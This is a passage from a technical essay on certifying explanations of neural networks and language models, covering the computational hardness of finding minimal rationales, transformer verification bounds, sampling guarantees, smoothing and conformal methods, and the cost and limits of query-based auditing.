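A program that could quickly check rationales for every neural network could also quickly tell whether any given logical formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A polynomial-time procedure can turn the formula into a neural network that computes it. We then try one assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. If the formula comes out true, we have a solution. Otherwise the network outputs 0, and we check whether the empty rationale is strictly sufficient for that output. It is sufficient exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

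Finding a rationale that is only close to the smallest is also hard. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the last column of the table gives an approximation factor that is still hard to guarantee (NP-hard for the baseline and random cases, Σ₂ᴾ-hard for the strict one). In two of the cases, this factor is $n^{1-\epsilon}$. Returning all $n$ features is useless as an explanation, but it is always within a factor of $n$ of the smallest non-empty rationale, so in these two cases it is hard to guarantee anything much better.

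### Adding a feature can make a rationale worse

For strict sufficiency, the greedy algorithm from the previous section at least finds a *minimal* rationale with one check per feature. For δ-sufficiency, it can fail to find one, even when each probability is easy to compute, because fixing another feature can lower the probability.

For the toy classifier $f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ on the input $(1,1,0,1)$, with uniform draws and δ = 0.6, suppose the greedy algorithm tests the features in numerical order. Dropping feature 1 would leave $\{2,3,4\}$, which has a probability of only 0.5, so the algorithm keeps feature 1. It keeps feature 2 for the same reason, then drops 3 and 4 and returns $\{1,2\}$. But $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ each reach 0.75, and even the empty rationale meets the threshold, with a probability of 0.625.

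A second pass would fix this example, but in other cases no number of passes is enough. Consider a classifier that reads two digits from 0 to 9 and outputs 0 when exactly one of them is 0, and 1 otherwise. On the input $(0,0)$ it outputs 1. If the digits that aren't fixed are drawn uniformly, fixing both digits preserves this output with certainty, fixing either one preserves it with probability 0.1, and fixing neither preserves it with probability 0.82. If δ is 0.8, the algorithm can't drop either digit, although dropping both would meet the threshold.

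To be sure that a 30-feature rationale is minimal, a tester might have to check about a billion smaller subsets. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that finding a minimal δ-sufficient rationale is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often consider interpretable. For strict sufficiency, the same problem takes polynomial time on a decision tree.

### Searching for circuits

The search for circuits inside a network raises similar problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons. These plain feed-forward networks also form a large part of each *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models.

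In one version, the task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that alone gives the same output as the full network on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but finding such a circuit is NP-hard. Other versions are Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the problems remain hard for shallow networks. Many are also hard to approximate, whether the permitted error is a fixed number of neurons, a multiplicative factor, or a small probability of a wrong answer.

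Less ambitious questions can be tractable, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit. This kind of circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but may also contain superfluous neurons. For a single input, one can find such a circuit by deleting neurons in any order until the output changes, then restoring the last one. This takes at most one run per neuron, but it doesn't show which of the other neurons matter.

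### An exception for averages

Global δ-sufficiency, which averages over all inputs, avoids much of this difficulty. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature to the set never lowers this average.

The reason is easiest to see with two output classes. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is 1, given the values of the fixed features. Two inputs that share those values, drawn independently, get the same output with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Suppose the tester now also fixes a feature that equals 1 with probability $q$, and this changes the probability of output 1 to $g_1$ or $g_0$, depending on the feature's value. The average agreement rises by

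$$2q(1-q)(g_1-g_0)^2,$$

which is never negative. In the toy classifier, with nothing fixed, the average agreement is 0.53125. Fixing $x_3$ gives $q=0.5$, $g_1=1$ and $g_0=0.25$, so it adds 0.28125 and brings the average to 0.8125. On the input $(1,1,0,1)$, fixing $x_3$ lowers the probability from 0.625 to 0.25, but improvements on other inputs more than compensate.

The greedy algorithm therefore finds a minimal global rationale. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the algorithm takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a transformer. The tester runs the model once on each data point, stores the outputs and compares pairs of points that share the fixed features. For 10,000 texts, this takes 10,000 runs and at most about 50 million comparisons for each candidate set. But Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that finding a minimal rationale for an individual input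 is NP-hard for neural networks, even if the dataset contains only one point.

This exception has limited use for text. A global rationale lists features that exist in every input, such as age and income in a table of loan applicants, but the seventh token of a prompt has no fixed meaning across prompts. Also, if every text in the dataset begins with a different five-token sequence, fixing the first five positions leaves each text matching only itself. The average agreement is then 1, whether or not the model uses those tokens.

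The rationale may also be one of many. For a classifier that takes a majority vote of 21 binary features, at a certain threshold every one of the 352,716 sets of 11 features is a minimal global rationale. The greedy algorithm quickly finds one of them, but that doesn't mean the other ten features matter less.

### Whether real networks are easier

These are worst-case results. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, they rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but training on text might never produce the networks that encode difficult logic puzzles. The theorems also describe how running time grows with size, so they cannot show that any particular model is hard to check. Bassan, Eliav and Gur say that their results don't directly limit the running time of heuristics.

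Some heuristics are fast. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a circuit-finding method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of network locations it examines. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that the method finds the smallest circuit or a faithful one.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur tried to avoid the search by training networks to output a rationale along with each prediction. During training, they ran the network a second time with the features outside the rationale masked or randomly replaced, and penalised it if the prediction changed or the rationale was large. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer language model, on film reviews (IMDB) and on pairs of sentences where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other (SNLI). These models took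 about a millisecond to produce a rationale.

| Dataset and replacement | Average share of the input in the rationale | Share of test cases where the rationale passed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, mask token | 29% | 98.1% |
| IMDB, random tokens | 50% | 95.7% |
| SNLI, mask token | 39% | 95.9% |
| SNLI, random tokens | 54% | 95.4% |

For comparison, Anchors rationales passed the random-token test on only 35% of the SNLI cases, although they contained 10% of the input. The trained models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on both tasks.

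This is decent evidence that producing useful rationales on a real transformer can take little compute. But the percentages come from testing particular replacements, so they provide little evidence for the strict claim that no replacement changes the output. A rationale containing half the review is also too long to be a good summary. And the method only works on a model trained for it, so it can't be applied unchanged to a model already in use.

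Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers don't yet know enough about real networks to say which assumptions would make the problems easier. They also cite experiments in which circuit-finding heuristics disagreed with one another or returned unfaithful circuits. The first argument seems stronger to me, because a poorly designed heuristic can fail even when the underlying problem is easy.

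The timings in the previous section are more direct evidence. Even with merged neurons, a verifier needed almost three hours to find a minimal rationale for one traffic sign in a small convolutional network. That network was trained on photographs, and nobody designed it to be hard to verify. Real networks may well be easier to check than the worst case and still be too hard to check exactly at the size of a language model.

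### What attention does to a verifier's bounds

Transformers also contain operations that widen a verifier's intervals. The main one is *attention*, which takes a weighted average of information from different tokens. The model computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Suppose there are two tokens and a perturbation can move each score anywhere between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average is always exactly 10. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately must allow for both being 0.12 or both being 0.88, so its interval for the average runs from 2.4 to 17.6. A better verifier can use the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which gives exactly 10 in this example. But in a real transformer the values change along with the scores, so the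 verifier must bound sums of products in which every factor varies.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem because they divide a set of activations by a measure of their spread. If the numerator lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier can only show that the divisor is between 0.01 and 1, its interval for the result is −100 to 100. The true range may be far narrower, because the numerator and the divisor depend on the same activations.

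These errors can then grow from layer to layer. *BlockCert* (2025), a method that extracts a replacement for each block of a transformer, includes a formula for this growth. Let $F$ be the original model and $\hat F$ the model assembled from $L$ replacement blocks. If block $i$ introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon_i$, and block $j$ can magnify a difference by a factor of at most $L_j$, then

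$$\|\hat F(x)-F(x)\| \le \sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\Big(\varepsilon_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1}L_j\Big).$$

If no block magnifies differences, the bound is the sum of the blocks' errors. But if each of 22 blocks can double a difference, the bound multiplies the first block's error by $2^{21}$, about two million. The actual error may be much smaller, but the proof can't rely on that.

### How far verifiers have got

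TinyLlama, with about 1.1 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model with a relevant proof, and the proof covers only parts of it. *BlockCert* proves bounds on how much selected feed-forward sublayers can each magnify a small change near particular inputs. For the model as a whole, it combines such bounds with errors measured on a set of prompts, and it explicitly does not claim a formal guarantee "for all possible inputs of a real LLM". These results do not show that a rationale is sufficient or that any other explanation of TinyLlama's output is faithful.

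Work on complete transformers has mostly addressed *adversarial robustness*, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier is robust around an input if no small change within a stated region flips its prediction. This is equivalent to the empty rationale being strictly sufficient in that region, so a robustness verifier could in principle check other rationales by holding their tokens fixed. The size of the model and of the region limits this approach, and a region that lets a token become any other token in the vocabulary is very large.

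Researchers are still trying to tighten the basic bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) works on exact optimisation of the softmax, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also aim to improve transformer verification. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes using formal correspondences between types of transformer and simpler machines that are easier to analyse.

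### Sampled text and closed weights

Even a perfect verifier would need a definition of "the output stays the same", which is not obvious for a language model. A classifier returns one label, whereas a language model repeatedly chooses a token and adds it to the text, often hundreds of times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible answers of 200 tokens. Changing an early token also changes the input to every later step, so the verifier would have to follow many branching continuations.

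Most systems also choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can then produce different answers, so a rationale could fail the strict test without any perturbation. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but a harmless change in the answer's wording still counts as a different output. A tester could instead check whether the answers mean the same thing, but a person or another model would have to judge that, and a proof would have to cover the judge's behaviour too.

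The usual workaround is to ask a question with a short answer, such as yes or no, and compare the probabilities of those two tokens. This turns the language model into a classifier, so the definitions of sufficiency apply directly. It also narrows the claim, because a rationale for the word "yes" doesn't explain the longer justification that the model might have written.

Finally, a verifier needs the network's weights, and the developers of many leading models keep them private. Outside testers can only send prompts and read the replies, so they would have to run every permitted prompt for an exact check. The developer could run a verifier internally, but outsiders would have no direct way to confirm that the proof applied to the model they were using.

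## What random sampling of perturbations can establish

A tester who can't run every permitted prompt can run a random sample of them. The share of sampled prompts that leave the output unchanged estimates the probability in δ-sufficiency, and the accuracy of this estimate doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set.

Suppose a model's output stays the same under a fraction $p$ of the permitted perturbations, weighted by the perturbation distribution. Each random draw then has probability $p$ of leaving the output unchanged, whether the set contains four perturbations or $10^{27}$. Over $n$ independent draws, the observed share that leave it unchanged, $\hat p$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Neither formula depends on the number of perturbations in the set. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about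 as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

### How many draws are enough

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee that holds for every value of $p$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep the probability of a larger error below $\alpha$, the tester sets the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solves for $n$:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

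For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or 18,445 draws. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many draws, but raising the confidence to 99.9% while keeping the error at 0.01 takes only about twice as many, or 38,005.

If the output stays the same in 99.2% of the 18,445 draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.982. The true error is probably much smaller than this margin of 0.01, because Hoeffding's bound must hold even at $p=0.5$, where estimates vary most. When $p$ is 0.99, an estimate from 18,445 draws is usually within about 0.0015 of the truth, so an exact binomial confidence interval gives a tighter range.

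A simpler rule applies when no draw changes the output. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of $n$ clean draws in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 10,000 draws, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality would only show that it is below 1.4%. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 0.047%, and the tester has to report that figure rather than start again with a new sample. A rationale with a failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 draws, so a tester who drew 14 such samples would more likely than not get at least one without failures.

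This establishes δ-sufficiency for one explanation of one output under one declared distribution. For the film review in the first section, a complete statement might be: "If 'great' and 'love' stay in place and every other word is independently masked with probability one half, the classifier still outputs 'positive' at least 98% of the time, with 95% confidence." The statement no longer applies if the tester changes the masking probability or the review. The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure, which gives an interval that misses the true value in at most one in 20 such tests. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the rationale and the number of draws before looking at any results.

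### Testing many explanations at once

If a tester checks 1,000 explanations separately at 95% confidence, up to 50 of the intervals can be expected to miss. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are right, the tester can use the *union bound*, which says that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities. Each test may then have an error probability of only 0.05/1,000, and Hoeffding's formula gives

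$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2\times 1{,}000/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\ \approx\ 53{,}000$$

draws for each explanation. That is less than three times the number for a single explanation, because the number of claims only appears inside a logarithm. But the total is 53 million runs.

Estimating average faithfulness over the same explanations takes far fewer samples. The tester can pick an explanation at random, draw one perturbation for it, and repeat this 18,445 times. With 95% confidence, the share of unchanged outputs in the sample is then within 0.01 of the average share for all 1,000 explanations. Some individual explanations may still be very unfaithful, even if the average is high.

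### Explanations chosen by a search

Often the tester searches for a rationale that scores well instead of testing one chosen in advance. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each of which preserves the output on 90% of perturbations, and the tester scores each on its own 100 random draws. About 86% of the time, the best candidate will score 98% or higher by luck. Its expected score on 100 fresh draws would still be 90%.

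The simplest remedy is to use one set of draws for the search and a new set for the test. The rationale is fixed before the tester makes the new draws, so 18,445 of them are enough however the search worked. The alternative is a union bound over every rationale that the search could have returned. For a 100-token prompt there are $2^{100}$ of these, and covering them all takes about 365,000 draws for each candidate that the search scores, which is about 20 times as many as the test on new draws needs.

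Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, uses adaptive sampling to search for a rationale. It starts with an empty rationale and tries adding each feature. It keeps the few candidates with the highest precision, meaning those that most often preserve the output, and tries adding another feature to each. On the toy classifier $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ with input $(1,1,0,1)$ and uniform draws, the single features have precisions of 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.625. If Anchors keeps the best two, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, it finds $\{1,2\}$ in the next round, with a precision of 1.

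Anchors estimates these precisions by sampling. Giving every candidate the same number of draws would waste most of them, so Anchors keeps a confidence interval for each candidate and gives the next draws to those whose ranking is still in doubt, the weakest of the current leaders and the strongest of the rest. A candidate that fails most of its first 20 draws gets few more. The search ends when a candidate's lower confidence limit exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Because Anchors checks the intervals repeatedly, they need to be wider than those from a sample of fixed size. Otherwise, some candidate would eventually pass the threshold by luck.

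Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that Anchors doesn't guarantee a small rationale, since its search is a heuristic and including every feature always gives a precision of 1. They propose linear explanations with at most $k$ nonzero weights, for which they can prove more. Features are coded as +1 or −1, and the weighted sum of the input's features must equal the model's output. In their example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that the applicant's low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11.

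Koriche and colleagues measure a linear explanation by its *relevance error*. For a classifier, this is the share of random inputs with the same weighted total as the original that get a different output. For a rationale, it would be one minus the probability in δ-sufficiency. A linear explanation can cover more inputs than a rationale because changes to two features may cancel out and leave the total the same.

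Minimising the relevance error is NPᴾᴾ-hard for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise a *fidelity error* instead. This is the average squared gap between the weighted total and the model's output over all the draws, including those where the total has changed. Their perturbation distribution has a parameter $\sigma$ that sets how closely the draws cluster around the input. At $\sigma=2$, for example, each feature keeps its value with probability 0.88. They prove that

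$$\text{relevance error}\ \le\ (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

At least a fraction $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the draws leave all $k$ features unchanged and so have the right total. The average error on draws with the right total is at most the overall error divided by their share of all draws.

They also prove a sampling bound that covers every permitted linear explanation simultaneously, so the search can use the same draws to choose an explanation and certify it. With 100 features, $k=5$ and an allowed error of 0.1, the bound requires about 2.9 million draws for 95% confidence. At $\sigma=2$ the multiplier is 1.9, so even an explanation that fits every draw perfectly is only guaranteed a relevance error below 19%.

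Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are conservative, and in their experiments much smaller samples were enough to achieve consistently lower relevance error than LIME. Anyone who wants a guarantee about the one explanation that the search returns could also test it on fresh samples, which would take far fewer model runs. The tester can compute each draw's weighted total before running the model and discard the draws with the wrong total. Running the model on 185 of the remaining draws is enough to estimate the relevance error to within 0.1.

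### Adding features to a rationale

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bounds to a narrower set of perturbations, which mask everything outside the rationale and then uncover a few of the masked features. In one example, an image classifier recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but uncovering three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". Such a rationale explains the prediction poorly, because revealing a little more of the actual image changes the classifier's answer.

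Write $x_{[R]}$ for the input with only the features in $R$ visible. The *stability rate* at radius $r$ is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{S}\big(f(x_{[R\cup S]}) = f(x_{[R]})\big),$$

where $S$ is a random set of at most $r$ features from outside the rationale, with every such set equally likely. Jin and colleagues call this *soft stability*, as opposed to hard stability, which requires that no such set changes the prediction. They allowed an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, for which Hoeffding's formula gives 150 draws per explanation.

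Jin and colleagues also use the zero-failure rule to certify what they call hard stability. At the same settings, 22 draws without a failure would be enough. "Hard" is misleading here, because the certificate is still a claim about probability: it only shows that at most 10% of the permitted additions change the prediction. They acknowledge that it does not protect against an adversary who picks the additions.

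They tested three image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 196 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each rationale was the top 25% of features as ranked by an attribution method. On images, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) gave more stable rationales than two gradient-based methods, and all four beat a random choice of patches. On tweets, the methods showed no clear difference. RoBERTa only classified tweets, so the results don't cover models that write longer answers.

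A high stability rate doesn't show that the rationale accounts for the original output. The definition compares the uncovered input with the masked one, and masking may already have changed the output. Suppose the toy classifier has input $(1,1,0,1)$, the rationale is $\{4\}$, and masking sets a feature to 0. With only feature 4 visible, the output is 0, and it stays 0 if the tester uncovers any one other feature. The rationale is perfectly stable at radius 1, but the output differs from the original. The tester can catch this with one extra run, on the masked input alone. If the masked input gives the original output, the stability rate is exactly a δ for sufficiency, with "uncover at most $r$ features" as the perturbation distribution.

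A high rate at radius 100 also does not rule out frequent failures after adding only two or three patches. With 49 of 196 patches in the rationale, 147 remain, and most sets of up to 100 patches contain about half of those 147. Nearly all draws at this radius therefore add between 55 and 92 patches, and the sample will practically never include a case with only two or three. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter variant that estimates a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest. This seems better for most purposes, though it requires more draws.

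### Proofs for a smoothed model

A tester can prove hard stability by changing the model. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) replaces a classifier with its average over randomly masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, and the smoothed classifier chooses the class with the highest average probability.

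Now uncover $r$ more features of the input. In a given copy, this makes a difference only if the random mask keeps at least one of them, and the probability of that is at most $\lambda r$. Each class's average probability therefore changes by at most $\lambda r$, and the gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most $2\lambda r$. The prediction can't change as long as

$$r\ <\ \frac{\text{gap between the top two classes}}{2\lambda}.$$

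With $\lambda=1/8$ and a gap of 0.6, the limit is 2.4 added features, so adding any one or two features cannot flip the prediction.

Averaging over all possible masks of $n$ features would take $2^n$ runs, but the argument holds as long as each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$, even if the choices for different features are not independent. Xue and colleagues therefore assign each feature one of 64 positions on a wheel. They turn the wheel through its 64 settings, and at each setting they keep the features that lie in a fixed arc covering a fraction $\lambda$ of the circle. Every feature is kept in exactly that fraction of the settings, so 64 runs give the smoothed output with no sampling error.

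How much this saves depends on the radius. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches, so a rationale containing a quarter of them leaves 48 that could be added. Testing every addition of up to two patches would take 1,177 runs of the original model, which is feasible and needs no smoothing. Testing up to four would take 213,053 runs, so the 64-run proof would then have a large advantage.

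However, the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the certified radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This is four patches at $\lambda=1/8$, and larger radii require keeping even less of the image. The smoothed classifier becomes less accurate as $\lambda$ falls, especially with ResNet50, an older convolutional network; transformers lost less accuracy. The bound also appears to be very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions to the rationales that would flip the prediction, they often found none, even when changing as much as half the image.

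Jin and colleagues report that sampling certifies more than smoothing does, because it gives useful stability rates at radii too large for the smoothing bound to cover. However, sampling only limits the share of perturbations that cause failures within these larger radii, whereas smoothing rules out every failure within a small radius. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

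The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, so the explanation may be false for the original one. This is fine if the developer deploys the smoothed version, although every prediction then takes 64 runs. The proof doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model already in use.

Smoothing can also protect an explanation against changes in the input. The technique comes from work on adversarial robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight robustness guarantee for classifiers averaged over Gaussian noise, which holds for networks of any size. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply smoothing to attributions. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute the attribution for each, and record which pixels are among the top $K$ percent. A pixel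 gets a certificate if it falls on the same side of the cut-off with a probability above 0.75.

With their noise level, the certificate holds for any change to the image with a Euclidean length of up to 0.10. We can be 99.9% confident that no such change moves the pixel to a different category in the smoothed attribution map. A change of length 0.10 could shift one colour value of one pixel by about 25 of 255 levels, or 100 values by two or three levels each.

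This guarantee does not establish that the pixel matters to the model. An attribution method that ignored the model and always highlighted the same pixels would get a certificate for all of them. Anani and colleagues found a similar case when they tested 12 methods on ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet-18, two gradient-based methods had some of the highest certification rates when applied to the network's final layer, because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers combined four images into one and asked for the evidence for a single class, these two methods pointed to the right image no more often than chance. They therefore measured faithfulness separately, by deleting the certified pixels and recording how far the model's confidence fell. The grid patterns still caused steep drops, which the researchers attribute to the deletions disrupting the network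 rather than to the pixels' relevance.

### Guarantees for explanations nobody has tested

A lender that explains thousands of decisions a day might want some assurance about the next explanation without testing it first. *Conformal* methods provide this by comparing new cases with old ones. Suppose the lender has measured the infidelity of 99 past explanations and sorted the values from lowest to highest. If the next case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its infidelity is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore no higher than the 90th old value with probability at least 90%. This argument needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the distribution.

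The guarantee is an average over cases, so it's weaker than δ-sufficiency for a particular output. One explanation in ten may exceed the limit by any amount, and these could all be for applicants from the same group. Like infidelity, the limit also depends on the perturbation distribution.

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) propose conformal limits on two properties of explanations. One limit keeps a faithfulness score above a threshold, and the other caps how much the explanation changes when the input or the operating conditions change slightly. They state that the limits are valid under exchangeability, and that reweighting the old cases can extend them to a bounded shift in the mix of inputs. Beyond that, no certificate holds, and they recommend that the system abstain.

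Exchangeability often fails in practice because the data change after calibration. Shakhovska and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which messages in Telegram war-reporting channels people would forward most. They calibrated sets of predicted labels to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a simple linear classifier, the sets contained the right label 93% of the time in January and 82% by May. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they adapted to the task, the rate fell from 88.6% to 81.1% over five months. These figures are for predictions, but a conformal limit on explanations also assumes exchangeability, so the same drift could make it unreliable.

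Their evidence about explanations is weaker. In the main experiments, they compared the classifier's overall attributions with a reference profile and accepted a difference of up to 0.20. The difference grew from 0.13 with 4,000 training texts to 0.33 with 300, while the share of correct prediction sets stayed at 91%. This supports their view that checks on predictions can miss changes in explanations. But the comparison measures whether the attributions stayed the same, so an attribution that was wrong from the start could pass.

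### A budget for a language model

With a commercial language model, every draw is a paid query. At one dollar per million tokens, a 1,000-token prompt with a one-word answer would cost about a tenth of a cent. At that price, the 18,445 draws for a single rationale cost about 18 dollars, and testing 1,000 rationales jointly costs about 53,000 dollars.

Random decoding adds a second source of noise. If a model answers "yes" to the original prompt only 97% of the time, even a perfect rationale will seem to fail in 3% of draws. The tester therefore needs to run the original prompt repeatedly and compare its rate of "yes" answers with the rate on perturbed prompts. Hoeffding's inequality applies to both rates because the queries are independent. Each perturbed query samples both a perturbation and the model's answer, so the tester doesn't have to repeat any perturbed prompt to estimate the overall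 rate.

The budget below covers both rates, with 95% confidence that every estimate in the row is within the stated error.

| Claim | Error in each rate | Queries per explanation | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 0.05 | 1,754 | 1.75 |
| One explanation | 0.01 | 43,822 | 44 |
| 1,000 explanations jointly | 0.05 | 4,516 | 4,516 |
| 1,000 explanations jointly | 0.01 | 112,898 | 112,898 |

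Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 requires 25 times as many samples, while going from one explanation to 1,000 requires only about 2.6 times as many for each test. The errors in the two rates can also add up. If the model answers "yes" to 97% of the original prompts and 94% of the perturbed ones, a test with an error of 0.01 in each rate shows that the perturbations lower the rate by between one and five percentage points, but a test with an error of 0.05 can't show that there was a drop.

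A drop of three points could mean that 3% of the perturbations reverse the answer completely, or that all of them make "yes" slightly less likely. To tell these apart, the tester has to repeat individual prompts. If the model answers a perturbed prompt with "yes" 70% of the time, a single run differs from its usual answer 30% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs differs about 8% of the time. Running each of the 877 perturbed prompts in the cheapest test 11 times takes 9,647 queries and costs just under 10 dollars. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover the cases where the majority is still wrong, so the tester has to add them to the margin of error.

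Some providers return the probability of each next token along with the answer. The tester can then read the probability of "yes" from one query. This removes the noise from decoding for one-word answers and shows whether a few perturbations have a large effect or many have a small one.

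## What random sampling of perturbations cannot establish

A rationale can pass tests on millions of random perturbations and still fail on one that the tester never tried. Sampling can put an upper bound on how common such failures are, but it can't show that there are none.

To prove this, take a rationale and two models, A and B. Model A keeps its output under all $N$ permitted perturbations, so the rationale is strictly sufficient for A. Model B gives the same outputs as A except on one perturbation, $z^*$, so the rationale is not strictly sufficient for B. The tester doesn't know which model they have, or which perturbation is $z^*$.

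1. Each uniform random draw has probability $1/N$ of being $z^*$.
2. By the union bound, $q$ draws include $z^*$ with probability at most $q/N$.
3. If they don't include it, A and B give the same answers, so the tester reaches the same verdict on both.
4. A procedure that certifies A with probability $c$ therefore certifies B with probability at least $c-q/N$.

If the tester may delete any combination of 100 tokens, $N$ is $2^{100}$, and with a million draws, $q/N$ is about $8\times10^{-25}$. A procedure that passes A 95% of the time will wrongly pass B almost exactly as often. The tester would have to run half the perturbation set to have an even chance of running $z^*$.

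Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) formally models an explanation method as one whose next query and decision to stop depend only on the input and the answers so far. Until such a method runs $z^*$, it gets the same answers from A and B, so it makes the same queries. Those queries cover at most $q$ of the $N$ perturbations, so if $z^*$ is equally likely to be any of the $N$, the chance of running it is again at most $q/N$.

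Under uniform draws, the rationale is δ-sufficient for B with δ = $1-1/N$, and the sample supports that claim. It is a mistake to infer from this that the rationale is sufficient for B under every perturbation.

The proof also assumes that, as far as the tester knows, the model could be B. Knowing the model's structure can rule that out. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows this for an auditor who asks whether changing one feature alone can ever flip a classifier's prediction. Its baseline for an arbitrary classifier is to test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs flip, about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$ pairs are enough to find a flip with probability $1-\alpha$, but there is no guarantee if the share is smaller. For a linear classifier, a single query is enough if the model's owner truthfully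 returns the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The step from the original input to that one is parallel to the classifier's weights, so it leaves the feature unchanged exactly when the feature's weight is zero. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model.

### Rare failures

A single exception among $2^{100}$ perturbations may never affect anyone. Failures at a rate of one in a million matter more in practice, and a sample of ordinary size usually misses those too. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate.

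| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 draws find a failure | Chance that a million draws find one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3 billion |

At a tenth of a cent per query, the three million draws would cost about 3,000 dollars for one explanation. A sample without failures also gives little information about how rare failures are. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

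Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about such small probabilities. Developers may run a model on far more inputs after release than during training, and some outputs are too harmful to allow even once. At 100 million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times a day. The inputs can also change after release, especially if someone picks them on purpose. Suppose we explain a refusal by saying that the request mentions explosives and that the model would refuse however the rest was worded. An attacker will search for a wording that breaks this rule rather than draw wordings at random.

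An average is enough when each failure does little harm and the inputs in use resemble the tested ones. If a misleading explanation costs 10 dollars to put right, a failure rate of one in a million adds a thousandth of a cent per use. Averages are also enough for comparing two explanation methods on the same texts, and an auditor can check them with fewer evaluations if the model's owner helps. In a protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the owner performs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations to support a claim about an average, where $g$ is the margin of error, and the auditor repeats only about $1/g$ of them. For a margin of 0.01, the owner performs roughly 10,000 evaluations and the auditor repeats roughly 100, ignoring constants.

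### Auditing from a record of decisions

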